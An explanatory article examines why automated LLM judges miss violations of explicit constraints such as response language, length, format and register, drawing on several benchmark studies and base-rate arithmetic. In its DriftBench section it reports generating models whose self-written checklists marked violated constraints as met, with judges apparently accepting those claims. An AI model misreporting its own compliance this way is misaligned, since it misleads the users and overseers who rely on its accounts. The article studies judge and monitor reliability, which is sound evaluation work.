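# Why automated judges miss violations of explicit constraints such as response language

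## What an automated judge does and what it means to miss a violation

An automated judge is a language model that grades the responses of other models. It may score a response, compare it with another, or pass or fail it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain in Spanish how a fixed-rate mortgage works. The chatbot gives a clear, accurate explanation in English. An automated judge reads the request and the response and awards 9 out of 10. The explanation may deserve that score for its content, but a reader who knows only Spanish cannot use it.

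*Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, to rate responses from 1 to 3. The prompt told the judge that a response must be in the same language as the instruction. When one test message asked in Chinese for help planning a wedding and the response offered that help in English, GPT-3.5 gave it a 3. Its explanation praised the response's manner and its grasp of the request but did not mention language. Someone who read only the score and the explanation would have had no reason to suspect a violation.

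### What goes into a judge and what comes out

Grading open-ended answers by hand is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed that a strong language model could replace the human graders. They called this "LLM-as-a-judge", and the name is still used. The judge receives a prompt containing the user's request, one or more responses, usually some criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write that a judge can return a result (a score, a ranking or a label), an explanation of the result, and suggestions for improvement. Many set-ups keep only the result. For example, the judge prompt in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) lists correctness, completeness and quality as criteria, and allows only one number in reply.

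In pointwise judging, the judge grades a single response on its own. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preference data and pointwise judging with work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading against a rubric. Zheng and colleagues describe practical drawbacks of both. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (20 models make 190 pairings), while absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging can also hide violations of explicit requirements. If both responses to the mortgage question are in English, the comparison still produces a winner, and the verdict doesn't show that both broke the instruction.

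A rubric is a written list of criteria in the judge's prompt. Some set-ups have none. In the baseline from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the judge receives only the user's instruction and two responses. Rubrics often cover general merits. The default pointwise prompt from Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and a template in a recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), lists helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Neither lists compliance with the user's explicit requirements. Under the pairwise prompt from 2023, the judge should prefer the assistant that follows the user's instructions, but it has to work out for itself what those instructions were.

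How much the judge has to report separately matters as much as what the rubric lists. In overall judging, it returns one score or preference for the whole response. In checklist judging, it returns a separate verdict on each listed constraint. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) formalise checklist judging in *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark for testing judges. The judge gives each of n constraints a verdict of 1 (followed) or 0 (broken), and the response's score is the sum of the verdicts divided by n. Suppose the mortgage request had also set a limit of 200 words, a bulleted layout and formal address, and the English answer managed the equivalent of all three. The verdicts would be 0, 1, 1, 1, for a score of 0.75. The average is fairly high, but the 0 still shows that the response broke the language constraint. With a single overall score of 9 out of 10, a reader can't tell whether the judge never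 compared the languages or noticed the mismatch and took off only one point.

Judging is still overall judging, not checklist judging, if the rubric names a constraint but doesn't require a verdict on it. *BYOL* (2026), a project on extending language models to more languages, uses a pairwise prompt whose first criterion is that the answer must be primarily in the target language. The judge returns only a written comparison, a preference and a rating from 0 to 5 for each answer. The comparison may include a verdict on language, but the output format doesn't require one.

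Reward models are even harder to inspect. A reward model outputs a single preference score for a response, and developers use it mainly in training. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes the model as learning a function R(q, a), where q is the request and a is the response, from examples in which one response was preferred to another. Training raises the score of the preferred response. The score usually comes with no explanation, and there is no rubric to read because the model learns its criteria from the preferences in the training data. If few of those preferences depended on the response's language, there is little reason to expect the score to depend on it.

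Developers use verdicts from both kinds of judge to rank models on benchmarks, to supply rewards in training, and to filter datasets by keeping the responses that score well. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also describes judges that monitor whether AI agents act as their operators want. A 9 for the English answer would therefore increase a model's benchmark average or earn a reward in training. In filtering, it would let English text into a supposedly Spanish dataset, and in monitoring, it would raise no alert.

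### Hard constraints and quality criteria

A hard constraint is an explicit requirement that a response either meets or breaks. A quality criterion is a property, such as helpfulness or clarity, that a response can have to varying degrees. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes compliance from task accuracy, and points out that a response can have either without the other. For example, the English mortgage explanation is accurate but non-compliant, while a Spanish one that miscalculated the interest would be compliant but inaccurate.

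*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check. A language constraint requires the entire response to be in one named language. A format constraint may require the whole output to be in JSON, a structured notation that other software can read. One of the paper's examples of a length constraint is "write 450 to 500 words".

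Register is the level of formality and manner of address that a situation or instruction calls for. Grammar often makes it checkable, though it sounds more like a matter of taste. *M-IFEval* (2025), which extends program-checked instructions to Spanish, French and Japanese, includes an instruction to use the informal direct form of address. In Korean, the verb ending marks the speech level. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car voice assistants, treats these levels as requirements and found that language-model judges without a rule-based check confused two neighbouring ones, the polite *haeyo* and the deferential *hapsyo*.

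Constraints and criteria are not always easy to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because nobody can say exactly when a response has met them. Even the checkable instructions they kept can be misjudged. If a user asks for an email to end with a particular postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, a program that looks for the exact characters will report a violation, though most people would accept the response. The benchmark therefore includes a looser check that removes formatting and ignores opening or closing lines. But ignoring a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit, so the looser check can miss a real violation.

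Whether an English answer is a violation also depends on the instructions, so evaluators have to decide what those require before they can count a judge's errors. The grading prompt in *ReFormBench* (2026), a benchmark on correcting the format of responses, instructs the judge to ignore the language of an answer unless the constraint names one, and then to enforce it strictly. Under that rule, the English mortgage answer is a violation because the user asked for Spanish. The wedding case is less direct because the user wrote in Chinese, and the judge's prompt required the answer to be in the same language.

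### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Once the true status of each response is known, we can identify two kinds of judge error. A miss is a violation that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a compliant response that it marks as a violation. If the judge returns scores, these terms apply only after a pass mark is set. With a pass mark of 7, the 9 for the English answer is a miss.

Sensitivity here is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of compliant responses that it passes. Other authors may reverse the terms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts a correct response as the positive case, so its "sensitivity" is the share of good responses that the judge accepts and its "specificity" is the share of bad ones that it rejects.

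Take 1,000 responses, of which 50 break a constraint, and a judge with 20% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Judge marks a violation | Judge passes the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response breaks the constraint | 10 (caught) | 40 (misses) | 50 |
| Response complies | 19 (false alarms) | 931 (cleared) | 950 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 10 violations and 931 compliant responses, which makes it 94.1% accurate, but it misses four out of every five violations. A judge that passed every response without checking any would be right about all 950 compliant responses and therefore 95% accurate.

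The reason is the base rate, the share of responses that break the constraint. When violations are rare, compliant responses account for nearly all of the agreement figure, so a small drop in specificity can cancel out a large gain in sensitivity. Here, one percentage point of specificity changes the verdict on 9.5 responses, while one point of sensitivity changes it on only half a response. The problem is clearer with a third judge that has 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity, which catches 45 of the 50 violations but raises 57 false alarms.

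| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall agreement | F1, violated class | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 100% | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Judge in the example | 20% | 98% | 94.1% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Stricter judge | 90% | 94% | 93.8% | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Overall agreement puts the three in exactly the wrong order for anyone who wants to catch violations.

The last two columns show common attempts to fix this problem. The F1 score for the violated class combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of the judge's violation verdicts that are correct. It equals twice the number of violations caught, divided by the sum of that figure, the false alarms and the misses. For the judge in the example, that is 20/79, or 0.25. The same judge has an F1 of 0.97 for the "followed" class, so the choice of class matters a great deal. Wen and colleagues therefore report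 both, and their best-performing judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.91 on followed constraints and 0.68 on violated ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It subtracts the agreement expected if two raters assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its largest possible value. In the example, 5% of responses are violations and the judge marks 2.9% as violations, so chance alone yields 92.4% agreement. Kappa is then (0.941 − 0.924) / (1 − 0.924), or about 0.22. Kappa was also lower than raw agreement for the human annotators in the first round of labelling for IF-RewardBench, who agreed 92% of the time with a kappa of 0.67.

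F1 and kappa are better than raw agreement, but they also change with the base rate. The stricter judge has a kappa of 0.56 when 5% of responses are violations and 0.84 when half are, although its error rates on violating and compliant responses are the same in both cases. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) objects to F1 and kappa for this reason and recommends the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. In a real case from the paper, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and was right on 85% of all responses. A second judge caught only 57% but was right on 90%, and it also had the higher F1. A judge that passed every response would have been more accurate than either, at 91.7%.

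They argue for the average because a weak judge understates the differences between models. If one model breaks a constraint in 5% of its responses and another in 15%, the judge in the example will report violation rates of 2.9% and 4.7%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.8 because the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.18 here. This is a good reason to prefer the average for comparing models, but a weaker one when a miss does more damage than a false alarm, since the average gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight.

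Reporting the two error rates separately, as Zhu (2026) recommends in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoids this problem. The paper advises doing so both overall and for each line of the checklist. Its judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers for required points and was wrong on only 4.72% of its verdicts. Nearly all the errors were lenient, as it accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Close to half of the points were absent. If only 5% had been absent, the same two rates would have given an overall error of about 0.6%, and the leniency would have been hard to detect from the overall figure.

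Chehbouni and colleagues note that the first studies validated automated judges mainly by correlating their scores with human scores. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But if broken constraints decided few of the comparisons, a judge could reach that level of agreement whether it caught nearly all of them or almost none. Measuring how often a judge misses violations requires a set of responses known to break a constraint and a count of how many the judge marks as violations.

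## How often judges miss violations of format, length, content and register

Three studies from 2026 tested judges on responses that violate these kinds of constraints, and their results conflict. In two of the studies, models had been told to follow the constraints, and the judges missed many of the violations. In the third, researchers told models to break a constraint, and the judges caught more than 98% of the violations.

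### Violations in ordinary chat responses

IF-RewardBench, the benchmark from Wen and colleagues, contains 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Some constraints come from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. The team used a checking program where one already existed. Otherwise, two annotators judged each response against each constraint, and a third person reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining cases.

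According to the final labels, the responses followed 74.6% of the constraints and broke 25.4%. The 25.4% is not an estimate of how often models break constraints in everyday use, because the team kept only responses that were clearly better or worse than another response to the same instruction.

The judges assessed each response against a checklist and gave all their verdicts in one pass. The table shows some of their F1 scores, alongside those of human annotators who had not worked on the original labels. The last two rows are calculated from the share of violations.

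| Judge | F1, followed constraints | F1, violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 |
| Passes everything | about 0.85 | 0 |
| Marks everything as violated | 0 | about 0.41 |

The judges score similarly on followed constraints. Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, scores 0.840, slightly less than a judge that marks every constraint as followed. On violated constraints it scores 0.251, less than a judge that marks every constraint as violated.

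The two F1 scores and the share of violations allow a rough estimate of how many violations each judge caught, which F1 doesn't show directly. If the scores were computed over all verdicts together, Gemini 3 Pro would have caught about 60% of the violations, GPT-5.1 about 54% and Qwen-2.5-72B about 17%, while each would have passed 92% to 95% of the constraints that were followed. The published scores are averages over instructions, so the real rates could differ by several percentage points.

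The same calculation gives the human annotators a sensitivity of about 68%. In a repeat annotation of the same responses, they failed to flag nearly a third of the violations in the final labels. Some of those violations must be easy to overlook or open to dispute, and a judge that caught all of them would do better than the human annotators.

### Format and length compared with style and register

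The base rate of violations differs between kinds of constraint, which distorts comparisons of F1. Wen and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both types of correct verdict and both types of error. Judges did best on numerical constraints, such as a word limit or a number of items, and on format constraints, such as JSON or bullet points. They did worst on style, which includes tone, genre and narrative viewpoint, and on situation, which includes speaking as a given character. Content constraints, such as a required topic or a banned keyword, were in neither group.

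Style and situation also showed the widest gaps between judges and human annotators. Vague constraints can't fully explain these gaps, since they would have made the humans less accurate too. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may be a poor fit for style and situation constraints, which depend on social context.

The benchmark has no separate category for register. A request for a formal tone would count as style, and a request to answer as a bank's spokesperson would count as situation. A required grammatical form of address would probably count as linguistic, a category that covers language and grammar. The results therefore suggest, indirectly, that judges miss more violations of register than of length or format. A rule about Spanish *tú* and *usted* is more clear-cut than a request to sound formal, but clear grammatical markers don't guarantee a correct verdict, as the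 confusion over Korean speech levels in *LoCar* showed.

Purpura and colleagues tested tone more directly. They asked models for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts in a specified tone, such as "formal and authoritative". Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. It scored each constraint separately from 1 to 10, and the team counted any score in the upper half as compliance. By this measure, each of the seven models used the requested tone more than 99% of the time.

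Those figures could mean that the models almost never got the tone wrong, or that the judge almost never detected it when they did. Two experts checked 250 responses covering every kind of constraint the judge assessed. They agreed with the judge at rates of 0.82 and 0.83, and with each other at 0.94. Purpura and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable, but they don't separate misses from false alarms or report agreement on tone alone. If 5% of the responses had used the wrong tone, a judge that marked fewer than 1% as violations would have missed at least four out of five.

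Length is easier to define, but a rubric can make a judge tolerate violations. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) used three judges (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.1) to score explanations that had to be exactly 35 words long. The rubric assigned 8 or 9 out of 10 to a response that was up to three words off. The judges agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90, but that figure doesn't measure whether their scores agreed with a word count.

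Judges can also notice a format requirement and wrongly decide that it doesn't apply. IF-RewardBench includes 50 instructions from a benchmark in which system prompts and users often make conflicting demands. Under the benchmark's rules, the system prompt takes priority. When the judges compared whole responses to these instructions, 14 out of 16 ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly. In one case, the system prompt required three bullet points and the user asked for five. Gemini 3 Flash listed both sets of requirements and then preferred the response that had followed the user.

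### Violations in long research proposals

The responses in IF-RewardBench are short, averaging about 1,260 characters. A judge may have more trouble with a long document in which one detail breaks a rule. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs. Each brief has five to eight hard constraints, mostly on content, such as budget, sample size or method. Seven models wrote proposals in response to the briefs, either in a single draft or by revising over six turns while the user asked for more novelty and extra components.

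Claude Opus 4.6 judged every model's proposals except those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged. Three human raters, who did not know which model had written each proposal, also labelled each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated for 109 proposals. By the median of the three labels, 30 of the 109 proposals violated at least one constraint.

The judge scored each proposal's adherence from 0 to 4, where 2 or lower means at least one clear violation. With that cut-off, it caught 5 of the 30 proposals with violations, a sensitivity of 16.7%, and passed 77 of the other 79, a specificity of 97.5%. It classified about 75% of the proposals correctly, compared with about 72% if it had passed them all. Because only 30 proposals had violations, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 7% to 34%.

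Kruthof also tried a checklist judge, which he calls a structured judge. Humans and this judge both labelled 486 constraints across 78 proposals. The humans marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none.

Two features of the comparison may make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. First, the raters often disagreed. One flagged 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, another flagged 86 in a different set, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. Second, the judge read the checklists of constraints that the models put at the end of their proposals, which Kruthof removed from the raters' copies. Those checklists were unreliable. In the main runs of five models, the structured judge found 229 stretched or violated constraints that also appeared in the model's own checklist, and the models had marked 223 of them as met and none as broken. Part of the gap may therefore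 come from judges accepting the models' claims that they had met the constraints.

### How the cut-off and the "stretched" label change the figures

In DriftBench, a score of 4 means the proposal fully respects every constraint, and a 3 means it violates none but stretches one or handles it ambiguously. A judge that notices a violation but describes it mildly will therefore give a 3, which counts as a pass if the cut-off is 2.

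A brief on measles outbreaks in the United States required excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. The proposal from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the limit at 1,000, but its checklist marked the constraint as met. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, mentioned the discrepancy, called it "ambiguously handled" and gave the proposal a 3. When it had to return a verdict on each constraint, it marked this one as violated.

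Counting "stretched" as a violation recovers only some of the misses. Of the 27 constraints that humans marked as violated, the structured judge marked 6 as stretched and 21 as satisfied, so its sensitivity to outright violations rises from zero to 22%. If "stretched" also counts as a violation in the human labels, humans flagged 61 of the 486 constraints and the judge flagged 26, but only 13 constraints were flagged by both. The judge's other 13 flags were on constraints that humans considered satisfied.

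The choice of judge also makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 gave a score of 2 or lower to 4.3% of proposals revised under pressure, while GPT-5.4 scored 26.6% of the same proposals that low. Human raters read 41 proposals revised under pressure and found a violation in 15 (36.6%). GPT-5.4 comes closer to the human rate, but similar rates don't show that it flagged the right proposals.

Prompting can shift the figures further. When Kruthof gave GPT-5.4 a more sceptical prompt and ran it on proposals from five of the models, it scored 2 or lower on 76.0% of the proposals written under pressure and 56.6% of the single drafts. Humans had found a violation in only 2 of the 26 single drafts they read. The two samples differ, but a gap that wide suggests that the sceptical prompt produced many false alarms.

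Kruthof also checked the structured judge against simple programs. Of the 234 constraints in the briefs, 104 contain a number that a program can look for, such as a maximum budget or duration. The programs and the judge agreed in 96.3% of the 2,981 cases where the proposal gave a usable value. But the programs flagged 0.5% of these cases and the judge 3.9%, so they would have agreed about 95.6% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.16.

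The judge was stricter than the program, partly because "stretched" again counted as a flag. If only "violated" counts, agreement rises to 99.4% and kappa to 0.37. With "stretched" included, the percentages imply that the program flagged about 15 cases and the judge flagged about 10 of those. That share is much higher than the judge's share against human labels, which fits the finding that numerical constraints are easier. But 15 cases are few, and the programs are themselves a doubtful standard, since their kappa with the human raters was also 0.16.

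### A test in which judges caught nearly every violation

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations that uses constraints from real users' messages. To choose a judge for the benchmark, they paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. They told Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 to each write two answers per pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. Four open-weight models then judged each answer against its single constraint.

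| Judge | Violations caught (sensitivity) | Compliant answers passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 98.1% | 84.9% |

Canaverde and colleagues conclude that detecting a violation is easier for judges than confirming compliance. All four judges were too strict on these answers. As a result, if only 5% of answers broke a constraint, about two-thirds of the violations GPT-oss-120B reported would be false alarms.

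The conflict with IF-RewardBench probably comes from differences in what the judges had to read and how they had to judge it. The different ways of reporting accuracy don't explain it. With the same share of violations as IF-RewardBench, the rates in the table would give F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.88 for violated constraints. In IF-RewardBench, human annotators scored 0.744, and GLM-4.6, the version before GLM-4.7, scored 0.531. One version's improvement is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

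| | Wen and colleagues | Kruthof | Canaverde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges behind the figures | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Four open-weight models |
| Source of violations | Models trying to comply | Models drafting and revising proposals | Models told to violate |
| Constraints judged together | About 5 | 5 to 8 | 1 |
| Violations caught | Roughly 54–60% (estimated) | 5 of 30 proposals | 98.1–98.8% |
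| Compliant cases passed | Roughly 92–95% (estimated) | 97.5% | 84.9–91.1% |

The most likely explanation is that the violations in SEQUOR were more obvious. A model told to ignore a ban on pronouns can use them in every sentence, while a model trying to obey the ban may use only one by mistake, which the judge then has to find. None of the three studies measured how easy its violations were to spot, so this remains an inference. IF-RewardBench offers some support, since judges ranked responses less accurately when stronger models had written them. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of those responses and the smaller differences between them.

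The choice of constraints also made the SEQUOR test easier. Before the test, Canaverde and colleagues removed subjective constraints, such as a request for a "creative" response, by keeping only those on which three judge models agreed in at least 70% of the contexts they tried. They also removed constraints that models tend to satisfy without being asked, keeping only those that each judge marked "not satisfied" on at least 70% of responses written without the constraint. The same three models were among the four candidates in the final test, so it used constraints on which they had already reported violations. The first filter would probably have removed many requests about tone or register.

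Judging one constraint at a time may also have helped. In IF-RewardBench, judges ranked responses less accurately as the number of constraints grew. But separate verdicts are not enough, because Kruthof's structured judge gave one for every constraint and still marked none of the 27 violations as violated.

The lower specificity in SEQUOR may have a related cause. SEQUOR labeled answers according to the instructions given to the writing model, and only some of the answers were checked by hand. If the model tried to satisfy a constraint and failed, a judge that noticed the failure would have been marked as raising a false alarm. Some of the 9% to 15% of "compliant" answers that the judges rejected may therefore be real violations, of the kind that occurs in ordinary use when a model tries to comply and falls short.

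The newest judges in these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had the lowest sensitivity, so differences in model generation can't explain the conflict. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well catch more violations in the same material, since larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same family in IF-RewardBench. These figures don't measure how many more they would catch.

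## When the response is in the wrong language

A judge can ignore a language requirement, as GPT-3.5 did when it gave full marks to an English answer to a question in Chinese. It can also prefer one language to another when neither is required. Most recent studies measure this preference, and some of their results are easy to mistake for evidence about whether judges ignore language requirements.

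### Whole responses, lines and single words

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) sorts wrong-language output into three levels. If a user writes in Arabic, the model may answer entirely in English (full-response confusion), write some lines in Arabic and others in English (line-level), or insert single English words or phrases into an Arabic answer (word-level).

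They also distinguished implied requirements from stated ones. Someone who writes in Arabic normally expects an answer in Arabic without having to ask, whereas someone who writes in English and adds "Reply in Turkish" has stated the requirement. An implied requirement has exceptions, such as a request for a translation, so a judge has to work out whether it applies.

In the tests, models broke stated language requirements more often than implied ones. GPT-4o wrote every line in the right language in 98.9% of responses when the prompt implied the language, and in 92.4% when an English prompt named another language. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were only 46.0% and 30.3%, because it tended to answer in English. These models are old now, but the gap between them shows how much the base rate of violations depends on the model being judged.

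The three levels differ in how easy they are to detect. For whole lines, Marchisio and colleagues used fastText, a language identification program, and skipped lines of four words or fewer because the program is less reliable on short text. Single words were harder to detect, so they searched for English words in languages such as Arabic and Korean, and for characters from other scripts in languages written in the Latin alphabet. This method could miss a French word in a Spanish answer. They did not use language models because earlier work had found that the models' F1 was only 79 to 86 (out of 100) for spotting mixed languages word by word.

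Some foreign words are acceptable, such as the English abbreviation "AI" in Japanese. Marchisio and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, then counted a response as wrong if even one stray word remained. A more tolerant evaluator would find fewer violations in the same responses and record fewer misses by the judge. Answers in the wrong variety of a language, such as Brazilian Portuguese for a user who asked for European Portuguese, don't clearly belong to any of the three levels.

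### What the GPT-3.5 test measured

The wedding-planning answer was entirely in the wrong language, even though the judge's prompt stated the language requirement. Chen and colleagues found the problem while inspecting GPT-3.5's output by hand. They wrote that the judge did not always obey the requirement and gave the wedding case as an example, but they did not count how often this happened.

They then ran language identification on every response and changed the score to zero if the language was wrong. The difference between each model's totals before and after this check is the number of points GPT-3.5 had awarded to answers in the wrong language. This difference was by far the largest for models tuned only on English instructions, which often gave reasonable answers in English to questions in other languages.

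The difference doesn't give a miss rate, because the judge's scale started at 1. Even a judge that caught every violation and gave each one the lowest mark would have awarded some points. A drop of 30 points could mean that GPT-3.5 missed the violation in ten wrong-language answers and gave each a 3, or that it gave thirty such answers a 1 and may have caught every violation.

Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with human raters, who were told to give 0 to an answer in the wrong language. The correlations were high, from 0.87 for Chinese to 0.97 for Spanish, but they were between total scores for 12 models, not between scores for single responses. All 12 models had been tuned on the language in question, either alone or along with others. The comparison left out the English-only models, which produced the most wrong-language answers. A judge could therefore have ignored language completely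 and still ranked the 12 models much as the humans did.

### Korean responses with unwanted characters

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked at answers that were only partly in the wrong language. They wrote 90 instructions about Korean culture and society, collected answers from 31 models, and had people score the answers from 1 to 5. They then read about 376 of the 2,506 scored answers (15%) and found 149 that contained non-Korean characters or sentences. One answer about South Korea's low birth rate switched between Korean and English within a sentence.

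The requirement to answer in Korean was mostly implied. The judge's prompt contained the instruction, the response, a reference answer and a rubric, but no separate statement that the answer had to be in Korean. The judge returned written feedback and one score from 1 to 5.

For each response, Son and colleagues calculated the judge's error, the gap between its score and the human score. They used a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the errors on the 149 responses with those on the full set. For each group, the test computes the share of errors at or below each value, which gives a curve. The test statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two curves.

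Suppose a judge scores 80% of all responses no more than one point above the human score, but only 55% of the mixed-language ones. The curves are then 0.25 apart at that point, so the statistic is at least 0.25. If the statistic is larger than chance would explain, the judge's errors follow a different pattern on mixed-language responses. Son and colleagues found significant differences of this kind, most clearly for EXAONE-3.0-7.8B, a small model trained on Korean and English.

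The paper's abstract goes further and lists unwanted language among the errors that models fail to detect and penalise, but the test can't establish this. A judge could produce a significant result by being either too lenient or too harsh on mixed-language responses. The statistic also doesn't show how many of the 149 responses the judge passed. The judges gave only an overall score, so their errors don't show whether they noticed the English.

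Models that mix languages in a Korean answer are probably weak in Korean generally, so the 149 responses are likely to have had other faults too. Son and colleagues found that smaller judges in particular struggled to mark poor answers down, so some of the shift may reflect leniency towards poor answers of any kind. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need pairs of responses that differ only in the unwanted characters.

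### Scores that change when the language changes

The second fault can appear even when every response is in the right language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of instructions and responses in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Each response was in the same language as its instruction, so there was no language violation to catch. They used four prompted judges, whose rubrics they also translated, and four reward models.

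On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while French, Italian and Spanish were near the bottom. Reward models showed a similar pattern and gave English the lowest scores. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points.

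Pairwise accuracy, the usual way to validate a judge, does not reveal this shift. If a judge adds half a point to every Ukrainian response, its ranking of any two Ukrainian responses stays the same. One reward model in the study correctly ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. When the team applied a single pass mark to all languages, the model accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

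Correlation with human scores can't detect a uniform shift in scores either, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, found that four judges' scores matched expert scores about equally well in English and German. This is good evidence that the judges could grade German answers, but it doesn't rule out that they marked one language more generously than the other. Any such difference would probably be small, since both are European languages with plenty of text online.

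Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested whether judges' verdicts change when the text they judge is translated. The study used LLMBar, a set of 419 items, each with an instruction, two responses and a label for the response that follows the instruction better. Yin had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite every item in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English, and told it to preserve any mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash then each compared the responses in every version.

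Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from those on the English version, and every judge was most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini was right on 77.9% of the English comparisons and 71.7% of the Chinese ones. In total, 14.1% of its verdicts switched between right and wrong, so about 10% must have gone from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. The translations may have caused some of these changes. Excluding the 19 items that an automatic check flagged as risky lowered the rate of changed verdicts slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

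A second part of Yin's test paired the better English response with its Chinese translation. The four judges called a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of cases. When they chose a winner, all four picked Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked Chinese in 15.0% of its comparisons and English in 2.6%.

Yin treated a tie as the correct verdict because the two responses have the same content. That is reasonable if the language doesn't matter, but a user who wrote the instruction in Chinese would normally expect a Chinese answer, so a tie would be a mistake. The high tie rates show that these judges mostly ignore language when comparing equivalent answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will enforce the user's language unless prompted to.

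### English answers next to answers in another language

Judges may behave differently when the two answers also differ in content. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. They showed each judge a question with a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of the 14 languages. They varied which answer was in English and which of the two languages the question was in.

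They measured preference for English by subtraction. If a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it is in English but only 70% when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 20 percentage points. A judge with no preference would score about the same in both cases.

When the question was in English, most of the seven judges favoured the English answer. When it was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still preferred English for almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the language of the question. Other judges' preferences varied by language. To save money, the team ran one judge, GPT-5.1, with the answers in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position could have affected its results.

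Zhou, Luo and colleagues call these preferences bias, since the task was to find the correct answer. But someone who asks a question in Spanish has implied that the answer should be in Spanish, so favouring the Spanish answer could be a sensible reading of the request. The experiment can't distinguish a judge that respects the user's language from one that favours Spanish text regardless of the question's language. Aya's preference for English when the question was in another language is harder to defend, because it goes against both the task and the implied requirement.

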